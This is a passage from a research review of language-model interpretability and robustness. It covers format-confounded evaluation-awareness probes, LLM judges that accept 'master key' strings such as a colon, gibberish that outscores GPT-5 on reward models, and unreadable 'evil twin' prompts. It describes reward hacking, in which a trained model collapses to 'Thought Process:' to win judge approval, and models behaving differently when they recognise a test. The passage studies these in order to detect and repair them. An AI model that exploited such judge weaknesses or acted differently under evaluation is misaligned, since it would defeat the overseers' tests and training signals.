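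For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used the SAE from Galichin and colleagues but picked candidate features by Cohen's d instead of by activity on reasoning words, so the two studies did not test exactly the same features. Token injection tests what activates a feature, so Ma and colleagues' results leave open how the feature affects the model's answer. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, examined that effect by taking features from runs in which a model solved mathematics problems with a chain of thought and inserting them into runs without one.

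None of these groups appears to have published a direct reply to Ma and colleagues, and the original claim is still cited. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) appeared four months after the first version of Ma and colleagues' study and cites Galichin and colleagues' features as "direct evidence" that SAE features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms.

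Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature could respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, or information about reasoning could be spread over many features or encoded nonlinearly. The 64-token limit narrows the conclusion further, because a text that short contains few steps of an argument. Ma and colleagues recommend using contrasts to generate hypotheses that need further tests.

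A later study suggests that the limitation comes from training SAEs on single tokens. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs in the usual way and others on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, using the same model and text for all of them. They looked for features that detect particular kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which a writer abandons one plan for another. They rewrote the test passages to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the change of plan. A feature from a chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while features from the two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs had the highest detection rate across the kinds of reasoning tested.

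The low rate for token-level features supports Ma and colleagues on the half of the definition that their injection test did not cover. But the chunk-level result is evidence against sparsity alone as the explanation, since all the SAEs were limited to an average of 128 active features. Averaging probably helps because a feature active on one word in a 64-token chunk contributes only 1/64 of its activation to the mean, while content present throughout the chunk keeps its full strength. Wang and colleagues measured detection on a fixed set of rewritten passages and did not search for texts that would make each feature fail, so their backtracking feature might still fail Ma and colleagues' test.

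## An evaluation-awareness probe that responds to layout

Researchers have also contrasted two sets of texts to find out whether a language model can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Asking the model is of limited use because the question suggests a test, so several groups have instead trained probes on the model's activations. In 2026, other researchers found that the results of such probes depend heavily on the layout and wording of the prompts.

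### The claim and its test set

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They built their main probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the choices "Yes" and "No". They recorded the model's activations once for each answer and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction.

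They then scored prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, labelled either "testing" or "deployment" (ordinary use). The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, which is the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size.

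Nguyen and colleagues found that prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so they concluded that the probe had learned more than spurious correlations. But they didn't check vocabulary. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from 400 prompts in the same dataset and got an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choices" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so a probe that responds only to multiple-choice questions would also do well on this dataset.

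Both original studies contain hints of the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some maths questions from users as tests. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model's score depended strongly on its chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message.

### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's context from its format on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Context is the prompt's purpose, either to test the model or to get help from it. Format is its layout, either a rigid benchmark template or free text. Crossing the two gives four groups of prompts.

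The standard probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the prompt's last token, trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user messages. The questions had a median length of 248 characters and the messages 113, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the questions' lengths, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. Devbunova trained a second probe, the paired probe, on all four groups.

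The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Source of the prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three benchmarks | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning dataset | evaluation | casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | deployment | casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
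| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format in all four groups. Probes on the other layers gave nearly the same result, classifying 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten messages as evaluation.

These verdicts may not be wrong, because the labels come from the prompts' origin, which the text may not reveal. A user's request looks like a test question once a language model has turned it into a question with four options, and the opening line of a dialogue looks like casual chat. The experiment therefore shows whether the probe follows format or origin when the two disagree, but not whether the model could have known the prompt's purpose.

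### Formal tone and leaked answers

Benchmark questions are also more formal than chat, so the probe might have responded to tone. To test this, Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3, the language model that produced the rewrites, rephrase the casual messages in formal, impersonal language without a template. The standard probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. It classified 88–91% of formal messages in benchmark format as evaluation, slightly less than for conversational messages in that format.

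Tone and template both correlated with the label in the training data, but template was probably the more consistent cue. The probe also reads only the last token, which in a multiple-choice question usually belongs to the final option. Tone may still have had a small effect, since the percentage of verdicts does not change when scores shift without crossing the threshold.

Some of the first rewrites accidentally included an answer, for instance in a completed "Answer:" field. Removing these answers raised the false-positive rate from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the leaks do not explain the false positives. The rate probably rose because the cleaned rewrites more closely resembled the benchmark questions in the training data, which had no answers.

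### What the repaired probe learned

Training on all four groups breaks the link between format and label. In the toy example, this would mean adding advice without bullets and bullets without advice. Of the three weight vectors, only (2, 0, 0) would then separate the classes.

Klein (2026) tested this repair more broadly in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, training many probes on data with and without a planted correlation. In one experiment, 90% of the negative product reviews and 10% of the positive ones referred to the writer with words like "I" or "my". In natural reviews, such words are unrelated to sentiment. For the most accurate probes on one of the two models, adding or removing a first-person reference shifted the sentiment score by 11% to 22% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. When the training data had no such correlation, the average shift was at most 8% in three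 of the four settings. In the fourth, probes for a restaurant's service also responded to opinions of its food, and shifts of up to 28% remained.

Balancing the data removes most of a probe's dependence on the balanced cue, but other cues can remain. In Devbunova's data, all the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise the source. Length is another possible cue, because the matching covered only two of the four groups and evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats. The MuTual lines are shorter than the casual user messages, and the real benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten messages.

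Wording may also reveal a prompt's source. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined SAE features of a small Gemma 3 model on the same dataset. One feature, whose top tokens include "Statements", activated at an average of 12.3 on the real benchmark questions and 1.7 on the rewritten messages. A probe could use such a feature to distinguish the two without representing the purpose of either.

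Devbunova tested the paired probe on a held-out fifth of the same data, so its high accuracy doesn't rule out these explanations. On new data, both probes classified all 920 prompts as deployment. These prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models. The model may not recognise such requests as tests, but the result doesn't support the idea that the paired probe detects evaluation in general.

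The repaired probe suggests that the activations contain a usable signal beyond format. The study covers one model, tests only linear probes, and uses stand-ins for casual evaluation and for deployment in benchmark format. Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

### Whether the published probes have the same fault

The 94.5% figure does not apply directly to the 2025 probe. Nguyen and colleagues trained that probe on pairs of prompts with identical layout, so the confound between format and context is in their test set. In the closest available check, Nayan and colleagues used Nguyen's method to build probes for ten Gemma models and scored the probes on the four-group dataset. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.75.

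Choosing the best of many layers raises a probe's score even when its direction is meaningless. Noël demonstrated this on probes from Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. With scrambled labels, the probes still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as the AUROC's distance from 0.5. Averaged over all layers, the Gemma probes had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.60, so any real signal may be small.

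Nayan and colleagues also report that a probe trained on the Situational Awareness Dataset kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts. They interpret this as evidence of a signal that does not depend on format. But their published rewriting templates add the same passage to every prompt, so the words that separate the two classes remain, and Noël reached 0.993 using word counts alone.

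The claim about model size is also in doubt, because the trend can depend on the prompts used to build the probe. Noël built probes from 36 pairs of framings, with one framing in each pair describing the situation as a test and the other as ordinary use, and applied them to four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across the pairs and was positive for 21 of them. The one correction Noël could apply to Chaudhary and colleagues' own trend lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.56, but that trend comes from a single set of contrasting prompts.

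### Models that judge by layout themselves

When Nayan and colleagues asked the models directly whether a prompt was an evaluation, the answers also followed format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the four-group dataset, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. This complicates the case against the probes, because if a model takes anything in multiple-choice format for a test, a probe that responds to layout may correctly describe the model's belief even when that belief is false.

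To check a probe against the model's belief, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. When the system prompt reminded the model of its role, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests. When the system prompt also announced an evaluation, the rate for HarmBench rose to 94.3%. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the model relies on cues typical of test questions unless it is told that it is being evaluated.

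Ten linear probes built on the original Qwen model did not reliably predict the sign. This is evidence against the probes even if recognition depends on obvious cues. But the training may have strengthened those cues, because its examples of evaluation were benchmark prompts.

Some evidence favours a real evaluation-awareness signal. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair introduces the other party as a real user, and the other as an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. The two prompts in each pair have the same layout, but the test again compared benchmark prompts with chat messages. Steering towards the evaluation side made several models mention being tested more often. However, the probe's score for a prompt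 was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer, with correlations below 0.19.

### What a search would probably find

None of these studies ran a token search against an evaluation-awareness probe, so we can only infer what one would find. For the standard probe, adding layout tokens would probably be the easiest way to get a high score. The rewritten messages crossed its threshold even though their purpose hadn't changed, and an option label such as "B.", like a bullet in the toy example, takes only one or two token swaps. The result may differ for other probes, as Graham and colleagues' search for audit prompts shows.

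Nguyen and colleagues propose that a language model could search in the opposite direction, using the probe's score to revise safety tests until they look like ordinary use. With a probe that responds to layout, removing the answer options alone might change the score, even if the test remained just as artificial in every other way.

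## Reward models that prefer gibberish and empty answers

Training a language model on a reward is also a search for high-scoring text. The model writes answers, a reward model or another judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge gives high scores to text without content, the model can learn to write it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which this happened.

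In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each of its answers with a reference answer and output YES or NO, which became a reward of 1 or 0. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model wrote "Thought Process:" and nothing else 94% of the time. Most of the other answers were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of all these answers as correct.

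### Judges that accept a colon

To find out how common the fault is, Zhao and colleagues gave ten such strings, which they call master keys, as answers to every question in five benchmarks. Four of the strings are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Three of the benchmarks test mathematics, from primary-school arithmetic (GSM8K) through secondary-school problems (MATH) to the AIME competition, and the other two cover general subjects. None of the strings answers any of the questions, so every YES is a false positive.

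The table covers eight judges from 2024 and 2025. The first two columns of figures give each judge's average and highest false-positive rates across the 50 combinations of string and benchmark. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of model answers with human labels.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.50% |
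| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.30% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.15% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.00% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.65% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.70% |

LLaMA3-70B judged 92.5% of the real answers in VerifyBench correctly, yet it accepted the master keys four times out of five. A developer who tests a judge only on real answers would miss this fault.

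The string that works best depends on the judge. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a single blank space for 66.8% of the questions in MATH and "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME problems, but it accepted "Solution" for at most 0.6% on any benchmark. Zhao and colleagues report false-positive rates of up to 35% for GPT-4o on answers that consist only of punctuation. In their detailed results, however, GPT-4o reaches that rate on a blank space (35.9% on GSM8K), and its highest rate for a colon is 24.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a colon for 53.6% of the questions in MATH.

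They also searched 1.5 million short phrases for new master keys, using a separate text-embedding model to find ones similar to three known keys. All six of the results they tried on GPT-4o worked to some extent. "Solution:" passed on 36.6% of the GSM8K questions but "The solution" on only 7.6%. Neither contains an answer, so the difference must come from surface features.

### Why an empty answer passes

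The ten strings have little in common, which suggests that some judges may barely use the answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and then compared the reference with its own solution, ignoring the answer it was supposed to judge. They suspect that large models are prone to this, which would explain an odd pattern in the false-positive rates of the Qwen2.5 models. The rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the model could hardly judge answers at all, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

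To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen, so the remaining false positives on that benchmark need another explanation.

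Another experiment fits the same idea, although Zhao and colleagues conclude from it only that the effect depends on the model and the subject. They told the judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the false-positive rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K but hardly changed on AIME, from 3.9% to 4.2%. A model of this size can solve most of GSM8K's primary-school problems once it writes out the steps, but few AIME problems. If it says YES whenever its own solution matches the reference, its false-positive rate should be high on GSM8K and low on AIME. LLaMA3-8B showed a similar contrast when it reasoned first, with rates of 77.9% on GSM8K and about 8% on AIME.

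On this account, a master key works because nothing in it contradicts the judge's own solution, and the particular tokens matter little. That seems right for the large general-purpose models on mathematics, but it does not explain why General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" and rejected "Solution". General-Verifier more likely learned to associate certain openings with correct solutions.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

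In their gibberish study, Zhang and colleagues looked at reward models that output a number, and the high-scoring texts they found were long. A language model in training normally keeps writing something like language, because training can only shift probability among texts that the model already produces occasionally. Zhang and colleagues got around this with the fixed token substitution, which scrambles each response before the reward model scores it. If the substitution turns "dog" into "Concat", training the language model to write "dog" more often puts more "Concat" in the scored text. The search can therefore explore gibberish even though the language model starts from ordinary prose.

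One substitution takes the token numbers from the language model's vocabulary and looks them up in the reward model's different vocabulary. The other shuffles a vocabulary that both models share. In both cases the program turns the resulting tokens into text and the reward model tokenises that text afresh, so it scores only token sequences that text would produce.

The search used 10,000 user requests for training, and the evaluation used 100 others, with eight responses to each. Both target reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark, and one built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives average rewards and the share of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request.

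| Text | Llama: reward | Llama: beats GPT-5 | Qwen: reward | Qwen: beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised, other vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100.0% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

The preference formula σ(r_A − r_B) converts a gap of 26.3 points into a chance of about four in a trillion that a person would choose GPT-5's answer over the gibberish. In response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the optimised text repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored +43.75, and GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

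The random sequences were 2,048 tokens long, the maximum length of the optimised responses. Their low scores show that the reward model doesn't give a high score to just any text unlike its training data, or to any text of this length. The substitution alone doesn't produce high scores either, since the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 before training, lower than random tokens. Repetition could still be a cause, because the optimised responses repeat tokens constantly and the random sequences rarely do.

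These strings work only when they are long, unlike the master keys. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the first substitution at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated response with the Llama reward model. The shortest had negative rewards, and all those of up to 1,792 tokens stayed below GPT-5's average. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average reward jumped from about +7 to over +30.

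They interpret the jump as a dependence on length, but it could also come from what the last 256 tokens contain. The search only received scores for whole responses, and reward models of this kind usually compute the score at the end of the text, so the search may have placed the most effective tokens there. Scoring the last 256 tokens on their own, or moving them to the front, would help separate the two explanations.

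It is still unclear what the gibberish exploits. Some of it repeats the name of a reserved, presumably under-trained vocabulary entry, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this contributes to the score. A different substitution works better on each of the two reward models, so the result is not evidence that reward models in general prefer one set of tokens.

Ordinary training is unlikely to end on such text. It involves no substitution, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, argue more generally that a reward will not steer a model towards artifacts that its starting version does not produce. This is reasonable for two thousand tokens of gibberish, but it does not apply to faults that the starting model already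 shows occasionally. For example, "Thought process:" is a common way to begin an answer, and the run that collapsed into it had a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### Stray tokens in rewarded answers

A model may also occasionally produce a random token in the middle of its reasoning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which documents a small language model trained to reason, gives several examples. The model wrote a Chinese or Tibetan character, or the name of an unused vocabulary entry, that had no connection to the text before it. It then mostly ignored the token and continued.

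Such tokens come from random sampling. The most likely token at these positions was a sensible one, often "the". But a language model assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the chance of sampling an unlikely one at least once grows with the length of the text. If unsuitable rare tokens have a combined probability of 0.001% at each step, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens has about an 18% chance of containing at least one.

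ZAYA1's developers believe that training then reinforced these tokens. For each problem, the model wrote a group of 16 responses, and response i received the weight

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / r̄

where r_i is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are correct, r̄ is 0.25, so each correct response has a weight of 3 and each wrong one a weight of −1. Training applies this weight to every token in the response. A stray character in a correct solution therefore gets the same credit as the decisive step.

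A faulty reward did not cause the stray tokens. In the reasoning stages, the reward came from automatic checks, such as comparing the final answer with the known solution, rather than from a learned reward model. Unlike the tokens in the gibberish study, the stray tokens did not raise the score. They were reinforced only because they appeared in responses that scored well.

The evidence that credit made the tokens more frequent is thin, because the account of these artifacts gives no figures for how their rate changed during training. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, which calls the general problem positive-credit contamination. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded responses from the first 50 training updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at the checkpoints they examined,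 including miscalculations and irrelevant detours as well as garbled text. The counts show that errors kept receiving credit, but not that the credit made them more common.

One remedy is to stop the model from drawing such tokens. Min-p sampling excludes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 10⁻⁵, the share of responses with suspected stray tokens fell from 19.9% to 0.1% in the most degraded test version of ZAYA1.

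Lou and colleagues instead reduce the credit that unlikely tokens receive. In their method, a token with probability p is suspect if

p < α · e^(−H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point and α is a constant between 0 and 1. In a rewarded response, a suspect token keeps only the share

w = 1 − λ · (1 − p / (α · e^(−H)))

of its credit, where λ is the largest share it can lose. Take α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and a token with p = 0.02. If the model is confident, with H = 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 and the token keeps 61% of its credit. If the model is unsure, with H = 3, the threshold is 0.005 and the token keeps all of it. The method thus spares unusual choices at points where the model had no clear favourite.

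Average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 28.63% with standard training to 31.83% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 40.55% to 43.79% for the 4-billion-parameter model. These gains suggest that the credit was harmful, or at least that reducing it helps, but they do not show whether stray tokens became rarer.

### Training on the failures

An obvious way to repair a judge that accepts empty answers is to add such answers, correctly labelled, to its training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it NO. A typical example is a statement that the mode, median and average will be found, with no working. These openings have little content, but none is literally empty or matches any of the ten master keys.

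They added these examples to an existing set of 160,000 judged answers and trained two judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, on the combined set. Another team had already trained a judge, Multi-sub RM, on the original set alone, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Master-RM-7B.

| Judge | Training examples | Average false positives | Highest | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
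| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.05% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.00% |
| Master-RM-7B | 180,000 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.45% |
| Master-RM-32B | 180,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.15% |

Ordinary training as a judge had already reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although a different prompt may account for part of this drop. The added openings removed most of the remaining false positives, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also helped against a different kind of string. On NaturalReasoning, the false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space and from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon.

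REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, repairs reward models that output a number, using the reward model itself to guide a search for its failures. The search generates answers with two language models, one that follows human preferences and one that follows the reverse. It chooses each token from the five most likely, based on reward and probability. With the first model, it favours low rewards to find good answers that the reward model undervalues. With the second, it favours high rewards to find bad answers that the reward model overvalues.

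In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. REFORM produced a rambling, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56, even though refusals count as harmless in the training data. An answer recommending dirt or cat litter scored +0.73.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, on the theory that these influence the reward model most. They then retrained the model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. They describe the addition as 5%, but by their counts it was about 10% (from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs in one dataset), probably because each selected pair contributed both a good and a bad answer.

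After retraining from scratch, the reward model ranked 62.69% of unaltered test pairs correctly on one dataset, down from 63.28%, and 67.01% on the other, down from 68.75%. With 512 pairs in each test, drops this small could be due to chance. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples, it ranked 51.51% of pairs correctly on the second dataset, barely better than guessing.

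The robustness test altered the test answers in four ways: padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspellings. On average, the repaired reward models lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse on capital letters. The results appear only in a chart, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

This repair does not cover gibberish. Pathmanathan and Huang found more overvalued bad answers when they chose from ten or more tokens at each step, but those answers were less readable, so they kept the limit at five to avoid training on meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their optimised gibberish but leave this to future work.

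Some safeguards leave the learned score unchanged and restrict when it counts. For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues recommend removing the question from the judge's prompt. In the stages that trained ZAYA1 to follow instructions, its developers gave zero reward to any response that failed an automatic check of the instructions, whatever the reward model's score. Such a check stops gibberish only if it tests for something that gibberish lacks.

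Neither repair of a judge or reward model has been tested with a new search against the repaired model, which is the test that matters most here. Zhao and colleagues tried their newly found master keys only on GPT-4o, and Pathmanathan and Huang used fixed kinds of edits. The sentiment classifier that Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained a hundred times was tested with new searches and remained vulnerable. Master-RM's low false positive rates are good evidence that it resists the ten known strings, and probably similar ones. They are much weaker evidence that it would resist whatever a policy trained against it might find, since the master keys were first discovered in a training run.

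## Unreadable prompts that still carry content

The gibberish that scored higher than GPT-5's answers on a reward model would be useless to anyone who had asked for a story. But other searches find equally random-looking strings that a language model responds to as it would to a sensible request. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues searched for strings that make no sense to people but have nearly the same effect on the model as a given readable prompt. These strings, which they call evil twins, are the main evidence that unreadable text can carry content.

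### Matching a prompt by its answers

A language model gives every possible answer d a probability P(d | p), which depends on the prompt p. Two prompts have the same effect if they lead to the same probabilities. To measure the difference between a readable prompt p* and a candidate p, Melamed and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p*‖p) = average of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ], over answers d that the model writes to p*

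The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give identical distributions over answers. It is estimated from 100 sampled answers to p*. The first term of the divergence does not contain p, so minimising the divergence means finding the prompt p that makes these 100 answers most probable. The search for p works by swapping tokens.

The table shows one result for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. GPT-4 wrote the second prompt after seeing the sampled answers, and the search found the third.

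| Prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 0 |
| What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | 4.4 |

A divergence of 4.4 means a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable after the twin. This factor builds up over the whole answer, so the effect on each token is much smaller. In a 100-token answer, the twin makes each token about 4% less probable, and GPT-4's question makes each about 15% less probable.

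GPT-4's question asks for much the same information as the original, so the divergence must also depend on how the model words its answer, such as its tone and length. A twin with low divergence closely reproduces the model's behaviour, but it may not be closer in meaning to the original than a paraphrase is.

Some parts of a twin are also easier to read than others. The twin of a request for an opinion on problems from using AI contains "Hay jy problem которы vil caused" and, apart from two stray symbols, ends in "To use zou AI". "Hay" is Spanish for "there is", "которы" is the stem of the Russian word for "which", and "vil" is Danish for "will", so someone who knows a few languages can almost make out the question.

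Such remnants are probably common because the search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess. Across 100 instructions, the search came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, compared with 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens.

Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse. In another version, they limited the search to vocabulary entries that occur in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 entries. This search beat GPT-4's guess in 94% of cases, so the foreign fragments and rare symbols were not necessary. Most under-trained tokens were probably among the removed entries, which suggests that evil twins do not depend on them either.

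### Transfer to other models

Twins found on one model often work on others, which suggests they do more than exploit a quirk of that model. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of the 100, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku, the only model below half, for 36. The models, which have since been replaced, came from several companies and did not all share a tokeniser, so the effect can't depend on the exact token sequence that the search chose.

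However, all 100 twins started from GPT-4's readable guess. A response can get the top rating if the model recognises the topic from a few surviving words, and the experiment didn't test those words alone. The results for Pythia, a family of models that differ only in size, avoid this problem because those searches started from arbitrary tokens. Twins found on larger Pythia models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer from smaller to larger models was weaker.

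Melamed and colleagues then compared how much the twins and the readable prompts depend on word order, and the result evidently varies by model. They shuffled both prompts of each pair repeatedly and recorded which prompt's effect changed more. In all seven Pythia models they tested, the readable prompt changed more in every pair. It changed more in 97% of pairs for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but in only 25% for Mistral-7B. They report no significant difference for Vicuna, but for the twins that started from GPT-4's guess, the readable prompt changed more in 39% of pairs (95% confidence interval 29% to 48%), so these twins were somewhat more sensitive to order than the originals.

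### What the individual tokens do

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed unreadable prompts token by token. They searched for ten-token prompts that make a model produce one exact continuation, on average about eight tokens long. Their main results come from 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B. They first deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same, then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile.

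| Kind of token | Approximate share | Effect of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 10% | deleting or replacing it almost always changes the continuation |
| Keywords | 39% | few substitutes work, and these often have a related meaning |
| Fillers | 31% | many unrelated substitutes work, but deletion does not |
| Prunable tokens | 20% | deletion has no effect |

The split between keywords and fillers is an estimate, because Rakotonirina and colleagues describe a gradual difference with no fixed boundary. The table counts a token as a filler if it had more than 50 working substitutes, and combines their separate figures for word-like tokens and symbols. The prunable share also varies widely between models. It was about 4% for OLMo-7B-Instruct and 29% for Pythia-12B.

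One prompt made the model write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Pruning reduced it to "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark. The word "critics" and the quotation mark make the result much easier to understand, since the readable original also ended with a reviewer's name, "wrote" and an opening quotation mark.

The last token matters so much because the model has to continue directly from it. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as frequent there as pairs in natural text. Some tokens can be pruned because the search has to fill ten positions even if seven would be enough. Digits, punctuation and code fragments made up 46.6% of the pruned tokens but only 24.1% of the others.

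The substitutes that work for a keyword show what information the model gets from that token. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Other substitutes were less closely related, such as "meeting" for "forming".

The term "filler" understates these tokens' importance. The average token had 303 working substitutes, only 3% of the 10,000 tried, and half of the tokens had 15 or fewer. This helps explain the earlier finding that evil twins are sensitive to changes at nearly every position. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing each token with a single placeholder for unknown text, and most single replacements would probably have had an effect.

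### Changing one word of the prompt

If a prompt carries content, changing part of the content should change the corresponding part of the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues found some cases of this. One prompt contained "Phoenix" and led to a continuation about "the largest city in Arizona". When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona". The rest of the prompt was unreadable, but the model evidently treated both words as city names.

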